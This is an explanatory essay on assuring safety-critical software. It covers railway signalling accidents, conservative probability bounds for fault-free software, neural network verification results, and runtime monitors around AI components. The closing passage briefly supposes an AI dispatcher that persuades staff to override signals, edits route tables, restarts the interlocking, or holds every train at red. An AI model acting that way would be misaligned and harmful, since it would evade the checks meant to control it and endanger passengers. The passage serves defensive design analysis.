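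Similar mistakes continue. At London Waterloo in 2017, staff left temporary test wiring in place, so the interlocking no longer controlled a set of points. A passenger train took the wrong route and hit a stationary engineering train at low speed. RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018) expresses concern that the railway industry may be forgetting the lessons of Clapham. RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2023) also includes a 2021 derailment at Dalwhinnie, Scotland, which happened after workers left unwanted electrical connections inside a replacement points machine.

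### Fort Totten: a train that disappeared

The track circuits on Washington's Metrorail system detect trains using a coded signal in the rails. On 22 June 2009, a track circuit near Fort Totten station failed to detect a stopped train, and the next train ran into it. Nine people died, including the second train's operator, and ambulances took 52 people to hospital. This account follows the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

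Five days earlier, technicians had replaced the part that connects the circuit to the rails with one from another manufacturer. To make the circuit work, they raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. The transmitter was also producing an unwanted oscillation. At the higher power, the oscillation passed through the metal equipment rack to the receiver, which could not distinguish it from the coded signal. The circuit then detected almost none of the trains that passed.

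A train that the system cannot detect receives no speed command and automatically brakes. Earlier trains had enough momentum to roll into the next section, where the system detected them again. But on 22 June, one train, which its operator was driving slowly behind another, stopped entirely within the faulty section. The system then commanded the train behind it to accelerate to 55 mph. That train's operator applied the emergency brake, but could not have seen the stopped train in time.

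The NTSB's probable cause combines the failure of the track circuit equipment with the transit authority's failure to make sure that its technicians used a better test, which it had developed after two near-collisions in 2005. None of the technicians interviewed knew of this test. The contributing factors include the lack of a safety culture, the manufacturer's maintenance plan and weak outside oversight.

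Each week the control centre received about 5,000 alarms for circuits that appeared occupied when no train was there, and 3,000 for circuits that appeared empty when one was. The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have made controllers insensitive to them. A 1980 study of how trains could collide had not considered failures of the train control equipment.

### Wenzhou: old data after a lightning strike

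On 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou in eastern China, killing 40 people and injuring 172. According to the official Chinese investigation, published that December, lightning blew a fuse in the equipment that collected track data for a signalling control centre. The control centre kept using the last data it had received, which showed the track as empty. Lightning had also disturbed a track circuit, which caused the first train to stop, and the signals behind it stayed green.

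The investigators blamed a serious design flaw in the control equipment, along with lax approval by the railway ministry and poor handling of the emergency. Lightning was the trigger, but railway equipment has to withstand lightning or fail safely. Whether anyone had formally verified the software is not public.

### The Cambrian line: a display that did not change

On 20 October 2017, four trains ran along the Cambrian Coast line in Wales without receiving its temporary speed restrictions, which gave people at level crossings time to see trains coming. One train passed at about 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h, and its driver reported a fault. Nobody was injured. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) reconstructs the incident.

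The line has no conventional signals. Instead, a computer called the radio block centre sends each train its speed limit and how far it may go. The night before, this computer had restarted itself after receiving a train's request to use track that the train had already given up. The restart was a right-side response, because no train could get permission to move until it finished. But it also erased the temporary speed restrictions, which were stored in memory that did not survive a restart.

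A second computer system, GEST, should have resent the restrictions, but one part of its program, the Operation thread, had failed, probably because of a corrupted database. The same thread updated the signallers' screen, so the screen still showed the restrictions as active. The signallers compared the screen with their printed list, found that the two matched, and let trains run.

The European requirements called for SIL 4, but the supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed GEST only to SIL 2. Ansaldo relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference, which works only if the upload and the screen fail independently. Suppose each fails after one restart in 1,000. With 11 restarts a year, about the actual number, independent failures would coincide about once in 90,000 years. If one thread controls both, they would fail together about once in 90 years.

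This case is hard to classify as either an implementation error or a requirement error. Nobody had written down that the upload and the screen needed separate data paths, so the programmers probably did not know. But the program violated a more general requirement that the screen must always match the data received from the radio block centre. The test for this requirement did not cover a software failure, and Ansaldo STS could not show RAIB any documented analysis of whether one failed thread could cause a violation.

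RAIB writes that the railway software standard uses "formal methods of verification and validation", but the phrase refers to a structured sequence of specifications, reviews and tests. RAIB does not mention mathematical proof in its account of how Ansaldo STS validated GEST.

The database corruption remains only a probable cause, because staff did not save the logs when they restored the service, and the system overwrote them. Hitachi, which had taken over Ansaldo STS, had to reverse-engineer the software and reproduce the failure in a laboratory.

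### Joo Koon and Tsuen Wan: new train control

On 15 November 2017, a train hit the one in front at Joo Koon station in Singapore, injuring 37 people. An extension of the line used a new communications-based signalling system from Thales, while the rest still used the old one. The new system surrounds each train with protective "bubbles" that other trains must not enter.

The first train had lost one of its two bubbles as it left the depot and the other as it passed a trackside device, according to official findings described in *LTA's explanation raises more questions than answers*, a blog post by the Singapore politician Giam. Torque, a Singapore motoring magazine, reports that a circuit at a set of points was incompatible with the new system.

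Stomp's *Joo Koon train collision* quotes a preliminary finding that the second train treated the six-car train ahead as a three-car one. The second train had stopped 10.7 metres behind it, according to Bernama's *Train was run inadvertently without software protection* (2017). If each car is about 23 metres long, leaving out the rear three would make the gap appear to be about 80 metres. The second train then moved forward and hit the first.

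Officials described the cause in three ways. The preliminary finding was a faulty signalling circuit. Khaw (2018), in *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, cites software logic that did not account for a particular combination of failures. *Causes for Joo Koon station, Hong Kong MTR incidents different*, a statement from Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA), refers to interface issues between the old and new systems. All three descriptions can be true, but a count of software failures would include the accident under the second and might omit it under the others.

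The Hong Kong incident in that title occurred on 18 March 2019, when two trains without passengers collided on the Tsuen Wan line during a night test of another Thales system. Both drivers went to hospital. That July, the government's investigators blamed a programming error. When a backup computer took over, it did not re-create the data needed to keep two trains from using a crossover at once. Of the railway cases, this is the closest to an implementation error.

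It is not public whether anyone had formally verified the software in either system. According to the Land Transport Authority, the software logic in Thales's product is customised for each metro. A proof of the general product might therefore not cover the parts that failed.

### What a proof would have caught

Unlike the 737 MAX crashes, in which software followed an unsafe rule, these railway failures came from equipment, data or conditions that the designers had not allowed for. The basic safety rules were mostly obvious enough that any competent specification would have included them. The last column of the table below is a judgement, since no investigator tried to prove these systems correct afterwards.

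| Case | Rule that was broken | Was it likely to be in the specification? | Where the fault lay | Could a proof have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clapham Junction | No clear signal into occupied track | Yes | Installation | No |
| Fort Totten | No command to drive into occupied track | Yes | Train detection equipment | Only if the model allowed missed trains |
| Wenzhou | No clear signal into occupied track | Yes, but perhaps without a rule on old data | Response to lost data | Yes, if the model allowed data to stop arriving |
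| Cambrian line | The screen must match the restrictions in force | Yes, in general terms | One thread with two functions | Yes, if the model allowed the thread to fail |
| Joo Koon | No movement into space occupied by another train | Yes | Interface with old equipment | Only if the model allowed unexpected signals from that equipment |
| Tsuen Wan | No two trains on conflicting routes | Yes | Data missing after a change of computer | Yes, if the model included the change |

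Clapham is the clearest case against relying on proof, because a proof of a relay circuit starts from the drawings, which did not include the loose wire. Most of the earlier wrong-side failures listed in Hidden's report also came from wiring or installation mistakes. At least three came from design errors, which a proof of the interlocking logic might have exposed. One of these errors led to a side-on collision at East Croydon. The list covers only failures involving inadequate checks or tests by signalling staff and contractors, so it does not show how common each cause was overall.

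At Fort Totten, the control logic responded correctly to a detector's false report that the track was empty. A proof that the logic was safe would have succeeded if engineers had modelled the detector as always right, but a model checker would quickly have found the collision if they had allowed the detector to miss a train. Logic that uses only the detector's current reading cannot prevent such a collision.

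A train that has entered a section and not appeared in the next one must still be there, so logic that kept track of past readings could have stopped any train behind it. The NTSB notes that Metrorail's speed commands did not use past readings, and it recommended a real-time check of this kind. False alarms made such a check difficult. If each of the 3,000 weekly alarms for missed trains had stopped traffic, there would have been more than 400 stops a day, so the transit authority was trying to reduce false alarms first.

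On the Cambrian line, engineers could have found the fault without foreseeing a corrupted database by modelling the Operation thread as able to stop at any moment and checking whether the screen still matched the restrictions in force. This check would have produced a short counterexample in which the thread stops, the radio block centre restarts, and the screen does not change. But the standard recommends formal proof most strongly for SIL 3 and 4, and GEST was a SIL 2 system, so a project that proved only its SIL 4 software could have missed this fault.

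The Tsuen Wan collision is the best case for formal proof, because the error was in the software and broke a simple rule about conflicting routes. But testing the same changeover between computers on a simulator would probably also have found the error, since the collision happened during a test of that changeover with real trains.

A more recent accident on the Cambrian line involved a different assumption, about braking. In October 2024, a train slid past the loop at Talerddig where it should have waited, and hit an oncoming train. One passenger died. Early findings pointed to slippery rails and blocked hoses in the equipment that drops sand to improve grip. The signalling did not fail, but a proof that trains stay within their limits has to assume a minimum braking performance, which this train did not achieve.

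### Failures on lines with proved software

None of the four cases involving software is known to have occurred in a formally proved system. This is only weak evidence that proof makes software safer, because most signalling software has probably never been proved. If a tenth of it had been proved and proof made no difference to safety, there would still be about a two in three chance that all four failures would occur in unproved software.

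No known public investigation has traced a collision to software developed with the B method, which is consistent with the good record reported for Line 14 in Paris. But the public might never hear of a wrong-side failure that harmed nobody. The Cambrian incident caused no injuries, and its details are public because an independent body investigated it and published them. A fair comparison of proved and unproved systems would need records of all wrong-side failures on both, and the amount of traffic on each.

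Taking doubtful software out of service can also be dangerous. At Hockham Road in eastern England, red and green lights told people when they could safely cross the railway. Network Rail, which runs the infrastructure, could not establish how the software-based system met its required integrity level, so it switched the lights off while the system was improved. People then had to telephone the signaller for permission to cross. In April 2016, a train hit a tractor on the crossing, seriously injuring the tractor driver. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch lists the lack of working lights as a factor in the collision.

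## From a proof to a failure probability

A proof can show that a program has no faults of a certain kind. A safety target limits the number of failures per hour, and the proof does not give that rate. Rushby's conundrum about the aviation software levels comes from the same gap.

*Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) is an early account of one way to close the gap, an approach that Littlewood, Rushby and others have since developed. Software without faults never fails, however long it runs. An assessor can't be certain that a program is fault-free, but may be 90% or 99% confident that it is. The extra work at level A then makes it more likely that the failure rate is zero.

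### The probability of fault-freeness

Let p be an assessor's probability that the software contains no fault that could ever cause the failure in question. Rushby calls such software "perfect". This is a stronger claim than "correct", which means only that the software matches its requirements, because perfect software must do what should have been required. MCAS on the 737 MAX matched its specification but was not perfect.

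A proof therefore raises p but does not bring it to 1. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the specification captures what safety requires and, if it does, 99% sure that the proof, its assumptions and the compiler are sound. Then p is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. A better proof tool could add at most one percentage point, so further effort should go into the specification.

The chance of surviving any period without a failure is at least p, which is especially useful for long periods. Software that fails at a rate of exactly 10^-9 per hour has a 99% chance of surviving 10 million flight hours, the fleet life in Rushby's derivation of the aviation target. The chance falls to 90% over 100 million hours and 37% over a billion. If p is 0.99, the chance is at least 99% over all three periods. The operational profile also matters less. In the earlier example, faster trains would trigger the wrong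 speed limit more often, but a fault-free program would handle them correctly, provided the assessor considered those speeds when estimating p.

In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) suggest that 90% confidence that the software has no faults could by itself satisfy the rule that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in the life of an aircraft type. But they doubt that the public would accept the remaining 10% chance of a fault if that fault might make the software fail on one flight in 100. The assessor also needs evidence about how often the software would fail if it had a fault.

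Let q be the probability that faulty software fails on a demand, meaning an occasion when it has to act. A whole flight can count as one demand. The overall probability of failure on a demand is then (1 - p) × q. Rushby points out that nuclear regulators assume the software has faults, so they set p to 0 and typically ask for tests showing that q is below 10^-3. Aircraft certification in effect sets q to 1 and relies entirely on p. If nuclear regulators accepted a p of 0.9, the tests would only need to show that q was below 10^-2. At 99% confidence, that takes about 460 failure-free demands instead of 4,600.

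### What a failure-free record adds

Suppose the software has handled t demands without a failure, and the assessor wants to know the chance that it will handle n more. If it is fault-free, it certainly will. If it is faulty and the demands are independent, it survives the first t with probability (1-q)^t and all t + n with probability (1-q)^(t+n). Weighting the two possibilities by p and 1 - p gives the overall chance of surviving t demands, and the chance of surviving t + n. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of surviving the next n demands after surviving t:

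[p + (1-p)(1-q)^(t+n)] / [p + (1-p)(1-q)^t]

Nobody knows q, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that gives the lowest answer. They prove that spreading the belief over several values of q cannot give a lower answer. This is an example of conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and then calculate the most pessimistic conclusion that fits those beliefs.

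The chance of survival is lowest at an intermediate value of q. Suppose p is 0.9, and t and n are both 1,000. If q were one in ten, a fault would almost certainly have caused a failure already, so a clean record would mean that the software was almost certainly fault-free. If q were one in a million, a fault would probably cause no failure in the next 1,000 demands either. The chance of survival is above 0.999 in both cases.

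To find the worst case, write x for (1-q)^t. When n equals t, the formula becomes:

(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

This is lowest when x is about 0.487, or one failure in about 1,400 demands. The chance of survival is then about 0.974, compared with 0.9 without an operating record. If n is only a tenth of t, x² becomes x^1.1, and the lowest chance of survival is about 0.996.

For long records, only the ratio of n to t matters. The table gives the lowest chance of surviving the next n demands.

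| p | No record | n = 10t | n = t | n = t/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.596 | 0.828 | 0.974 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.927 | 0.974 | 0.996 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.9996 |

A long failure-free record can make up for weak initial confidence that the software has no faults. An assessor who starts with a confidence of 0.5 and has a record ten times as long as the period ahead can claim a 0.974 probability of no failure in that period. An assessor who starts at 0.9 can make the same claim with a record only as long as the period ahead.

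Strigini and Povyakalo warn that an assumption can look pessimistic and still give an optimistic answer. Suppose an assessor who knows nothing about q treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This assumes that faulty software fails on half of its demands on average, but 1,000 failure-free demands almost rule out software that bad. With p at 0.9, the calculated chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands is then about 1 in 18,000, whereas the worst-case method gives 1 in 38.

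### A fleet that grows gradually

Rushby and colleagues use this bound to explain how aircraft certification can work when flight tests are so short. An aircraft type may make 10^8 to 10^9 flights in its life, but perhaps only 1,000 before certification. If p is 0.9, such a short record leaves the bound for the type's whole life barely above 0.9.

But certifiers can predict a fleet's life in stages, because only a few aircraft fly at first. If these make 1,000 flights in their first few months, the bound for that period is 0.974. If no failure occurs, the record grows to 2,000 flights, which supports the same claim for the next 2,000. The record has to double about 16 times to grow from 1,000 flights to the 62 million that the A320 series had made by 2014. Once the fleet stops growing, the bound rises. If a fleet has flown at a steady pace for ten years, the eleventh year adds only a tenth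 to its record, so the bound for that year is 0.996.

Multiplying 0.974 by itself 16 times gives 0.65, which is too pessimistic because each stage assumes a different worst value of q, and the software has only one value. Before the first flight, the chance of getting through every stage is at least 0.9.

Gradual growth limits the number of flights before the first failure reveals a fault, though it does not make the fault less likely. This helps only if people act on that failure. The 737 MAX stayed in service after the Lion Air crash, and a second aircraft crashed less than five months later.

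In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose a way to plan such a roll-out so that the risk stays acceptable while safe operation provides evidence to justify a larger fleet. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), they cite the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear accident as examples of how badly wrong an assessment made before operation can be.

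### A simple backup that may be perfect

At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, either the main protection system or its hard-wired backup can shut down the reactor. The main system contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for a believable claim of perfection, but the backup is much simpler. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) grew out of the difficulty of assessing this pair.

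An assessor cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels, as the Knight and Leveson experiment showed. Littlewood and Rushby show that multiplication is valid if the assessor uses a different kind of number for the backup. Let a be the probability that the main channel fails on a demand, and b the probability that the backup is imperfect. The argument is as follows:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
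2. The backup can fail only if it is imperfect. The chance of system failure is therefore no more than the chance that the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect.
3. Imperfection is a permanent property of the backup. A failure of the main channel may mean that this demand is difficult, but it does not change the probability b that the backup contains a fault.
4. The chance of system failure is therefore at most a × b.

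For example, if a is 10^-3 and b is 10^-2, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. This bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect backup fails every time the main channel does.

The result has three conditions:

- Either channel can make the system safe by itself, and the two share little or no equipment.
- A perfect backup never fails. A valid proof alone does not guarantee this, because the specification may be wrong.
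- The assessor knows a and b, or has independent doubts about them.

The last condition is hard to meet. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the plant well or badly. If they understood it well, a is 10^-4 and b is 10^-3. If they did not, a is 10^-2 and b is 10^-1. Multiplying the average of a by the average of b gives about 2.6 × 10^-4. But averaging the product ab over the two cases gives 5 × 10^-4, about twice as much, because both channels are poor in the same case.

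Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding C, the probability of a problem that makes both channels fail, so the bound becomes approximately C + a × b. They suggest 10^-5 as a cautious value for C, which raises the total in the example to 2 × 10^-5. Reducing a and b to 10^-4 each would lower their product to 10^-8, but the total would stay just above 10^-5. To claim a much lower probability, the assessor needs strong evidence that the two channels share no misunderstanding. A proof of the backup against the same requirements does not provide that evidence.

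They also describe a method that multiplies the claims and adds the doubts, without requiring the doubts to be independent. If an assessor is 95% confident that a is below 10^-4 and 90% confident that b is below 10^-4, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the failure probability is below 10^-8. But the remaining 15% doubt is far too large for the result to count as a failure probability of 10^-8.

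In 2005, a requirement error defeated a backup on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. Two engines lost power because the tanks that fed them were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers for moving fuel, and the one judged healthier was in charge. It gave correct commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. A separate unit could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers had misjudged what counted as a healthy computer, which disabled both the fuel transfer and the warning. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

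Littlewood and Rushby recommend that a backup or monitor check a safety property directly, such as whether the fuel is in the right tanks, instead of repeating the detailed software requirements. They extend the theorem to aircraft systems in which a simple monitor can shut down a complex channel. A monitor can also cause harm by acting when nothing is wrong. On an American Airlines A300 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as bad data and triggered a reset. The aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor met its requirements, so a proof against them would have succeeded.

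### Where the confidence comes from

Everything so far depends on p, or on b in the two-channel case. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence. A company may have built similar products by the same process and found no faults in them, or it may know from experience what share of faults its checks usually catch. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* (2018) develops the first approach for cases where several earlier systems have run for a long time without failure.

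The evidence for p is usually limited. By the formula given earlier for a development method's past successes, a p of 0.99 requires 98 earlier systems with no known faults, and few companies build that many similar systems. Even then, nobody can be certain that the earlier systems were fault-free, because a fault may not have caused a failure yet. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore replace the failure probability of zero with a very small one, which still gives useful predictions, but not for an unlimited future.

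Experts may not be good at estimating p either. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. An expert in critical software sees comparatively few products and may never learn whether a good one was fault-free. But in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider expert judgement unavoidable, because evidence rarely makes a safety claim certain. With conservative Bayesian inference, the expert has to defend one number instead of a complete distribution for q, but the result can still be wrong if that number is too high.

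Littlewood and Rushby consider values of b between 10^-2 and 10^-4 credible, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing them. Rushby also estimates from aircraft incidents that recent software may fail at around 10^-7 per hour or worse, and he thinks testing plausibly keeps q below 10^-3. From these figures he suggests that level A may deliver a probability of imperfection of only about 10^-4.

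Even a 10^-4 probability of imperfection looks optimistic. If q is below 10^-3, the probability of imperfection has to be above 10^-4 to produce that failure rate. The Malaysia Airlines and Qantas upsets alone exposed two faulty programs, so 10^-4 would fit only if airlines had about 20,000 comparable programs in service. The figure is easier to defend if it covers only faults that could destroy an aircraft, since both aircraft landed safely.

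In 2014, Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers questions such as how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of DO-178C objectives might ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. They also proposed counting how many such systems had been in service without this kind of failure. They acknowledged that both methods have weaknesses.

### After a failure or a software change

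Under Strigini and Povyakalo's bound, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance of surviving further demands to zero. The failure shows that the software has a fault, and the worst value of q is then close to 1. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as realistic, because engineers who find a design fault in a critical product normally withdraw the product or make a new case for it.

In November 2025, Salako and Muhammad derived a more general solution that includes Strigini and Povyakalo's bound as a special case. It lets the assessor assign probabilities to several ranges of failure probability and use a record that includes failures. The assessor can keep some confidence after a failure if there was already good evidence that the software, even if imperfect, was very reliable.

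Their figures also show how much more testing a cautious assessor needs. Suppose the goal is a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands without a failure. An assessor who starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure. A cautious assessor accepts only the total probability that this belief gives to each of three ranges of failure probability, and assumes the worst within each range. In one of their examples, this assessor needs 46,861 demands. If one failure occurs, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

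In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that a vague failure record can make a supposedly cautious claim too optimistic. They consider a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene, and that can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. If the record shows only "one failure", enough failure-free operation can restore the assessor's confidence, but if it shows "one false alarm", no amount may be enough. This is because the assessor may not have ruled out that a good monitor fails only by missing dangers, in which case a false alarm is strong evidence that this monitor is not good. Confidence can recover if the assessor has evidence that even good monitors make both kinds of error.

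A software update raises a different problem, because the operating record belongs to the old version. Ignoring that record wastes evidence, but counting all of it assumes that the update did no harm. The A320 release that Airbus withdrew in 2025 shows why that assumption is risky. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) found that the old record can contribute substantially to predicting the new version's reliability, especially while the new version has little operating experience. How much it contributes depends on the strength of the analysis showing that the change did not reduce safety.

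As a rough illustration, suppose the old version has a p of 0.9 and a record ten times as long as the period ahead, so its bound is 0.996. If engineers are 95% sure that the update adds no new way to fail, the bound for the new version is 0.95 × 0.996, or about 0.946. The chance of failure could be as high as 5.4%, nearly all of it due to doubt about the update.

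## What can be proved about AI-controlled systems

Suppose a railway uses one AI system to decide which train goes first through a junction, and another to watch the track ahead through a camera. Engineers could try to prove that the trained AI has some property, that the conventional software around it blocks unsafe decisions, or that the trains never hit anything. Tools can already prove some properties of trained AI, and the methods railways have used for decades often work for the conventional software. A proof about collisions also needs a mathematical model of the trains, the track and anything that might get in the way.

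Most AI-controlled systems use neural networks, which are formulas with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training sets automatically from examples. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from Airbus, the French railway SNCF, Thales and others, points out that data determine how a network behaves, whereas ordinary software follows instructions. This is a problem in aviation, because DO-178C requires engineers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that engineers cannot do this for a network, because its parameters do not usually correspond to requirements. But a network that stops learning before it enters service is a fixed program, so a tool can analyse it.

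### How a verifier handles a network

A network calculates in layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its parameters and adds up the results. In many networks, it then applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The engineer gives the verifier a set of inputs and a description of the unsafe outputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the verifier's task as showing that no input in the set leads to an unsafe output.

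Take a network with one input x, between -1 and 1, and two units. One unit calculates a = ReLU(x), the other calculates b = ReLU(-x), and the output is y = a + b. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Simple interval analysis puts a and b each between 0 and 1, so y could be as high as 2, and the analyser raises a false alarm. The intervals do not record that a and b are never both positive. Splitting the problem into cases solves this:

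| Case | a | b | y | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is 0 or more | x | 0 | x | 1 |
| x is below 0 | 0 | -x | -x | 1 |

Within each case the network is an ordinary linear formula, which standard methods handle quickly.

Each unit can double the number of cases, just as each two-valued variable can double the number of states in model checking. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that plain case-splitting is therefore too slow for large networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reduced the work by postponing the splits. It lets units break the ReLU rule temporarily while it searches for an unsafe output, then corrects them one by one, and splits on a unit only after correcting it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each unit's sum, and a unit whose sum can only be positive needs no split. Splitting on about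 a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

The problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method is fast in every case. The best current tools enclose each unit's output between two straight lines, use graphics processors to pass these bounds through the network, and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for a certified aircraft computer. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice ("clear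 of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give bad advice between the tested points. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties to prove. One forbids "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved it for 42 networks in about eight hours. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four.

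A third property failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which there was a result. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and Katz and colleagues report that this turned out to be acceptable, so the mistake was in the property. Engineers can misstate a requirement even for a system with only five numerical inputs and five possible outputs.

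Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, and its developers acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee a sound result.

These proofs are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on many of the queries.

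Each proof covers a single piece of advice. It does not show that two aircraft following the advice will stay apart, because that also depends on how quickly they turn and whether the sensors measure the distance correctly.

### What the tools of 2026 can handle

Eight teams took part in the competition in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), and eleven took part in 2026. The 2026 winner settled 94% of the 3,373 queries in the main track. The table gives the winner's results on some of these queries.

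| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | Rules about turning advice | 139 proved and 47 refuted, of 186 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when one, several or all pixels change slightly | 18 proved, of 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 proved, of 200 |
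| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The label stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | None proved and 36 refuted, of 45 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the winner proved every property it was given for VGG16. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they multiply calculated values by one another, so splitting them into cases does not produce simple linear formulas.

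Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but a false proof among them would probably go unnoticed because the transformer problems excluded most cases with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. An invalid counterexample mostly wastes time, but a false proof could lead to an unsafe network entering service. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

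Language models are harder still, partly because they accept so many inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^94 possible inputs of 20 tokens. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one, so a practical proof needs a set of inputs with more structure than "any text up to this length". *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports guaranteed bounds for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The bounds apply to individual attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, and not to the model's answers.

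### Why nobody can specify a person on the track

The ACAS Xu inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can express "the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left" as a few inequalities. A camera produces a grid of pixel values, and nobody has a formula that identifies which grids show a person on the track, in any posture, clothing and weather. With such a formula, the railway would not need the network. Delseny and colleagues include "specifiability" among the main challenges in certifying machine learning.

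Proofs about vision therefore usually start from one labelled picture and show that the network gives the same answer for every picture whose pixels differ only slightly from it. For a simplified object detector in the 2026 competition, the property to prove was that at least one box in the output still marked the same object. The winner proved 66 of 72 such properties. A network that is stable in this way can still be inaccurate, for example by consistently overlooking people in dark clothing.

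The changes are also small. Durand and colleagues note that pixel noise can represent realistic sensor errors but not changes in brightness, colour saturation or scale. One set of problems in the competition models a moving camera, and the winner proved 93 of the 100 properties. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a train at 80 km/h covers in less than half a microsecond.

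Researchers have also tried using a second network in place of the missing specification. They train it to draw pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four more numbers controlling the surroundings. The verifier then checks whether the distance estimated from the picture matches the chosen one. This makes the problem manageable because an engineer can specify ranges for five numbers. The winning verifier proved 8 of 21 such properties and refuted 12. The proofs cover only pictures that the second network can draw, so they do not apply in fog if it never draws fog.

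### Monitors around the network

If engineers can write a safety rule as a formula over a network's inputs and outputs, they can also enforce it while the system runs. A runtime monitor is a simple, separately verified component that blocks or replaces unsafe commands from a complex one. For ACAS Xu, a few lines of ordinary code could forbid "clear of conflict" whenever another aircraft was close and directly ahead. This requires no proof that the network obeys the rule, although such a proof would show that the monitor never has to override the network.

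Railways already have a monitor of this kind in the interlocking. Suppose an AI dispatcher chooses the order of trains at the two-route junction described earlier and sends its requests to the proved program. It requests route A and, a second later, route B. The rule "Clear B" can run only when the lock is off, so the program rejects the second request and signal B stays red. The original proof allowed the rules to run in any order, so it covers every possible sequence of requests, including those from a faulty dispatcher or one that an attacker controls. The dispatcher therefore cannot clear two conflicting routes, even if nobody understands how it works.

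This argument requires that the AI can affect the signals only through its requests to the interlocking. If it can also edit the route tables, restart the interlocking or persuade staff to override a red signal, engineers have to protect those paths separately. The interlocking also does not ensure that the AI dispatches trains competently. The AI could still hold every train at red or leave one standing in a burning tunnel.

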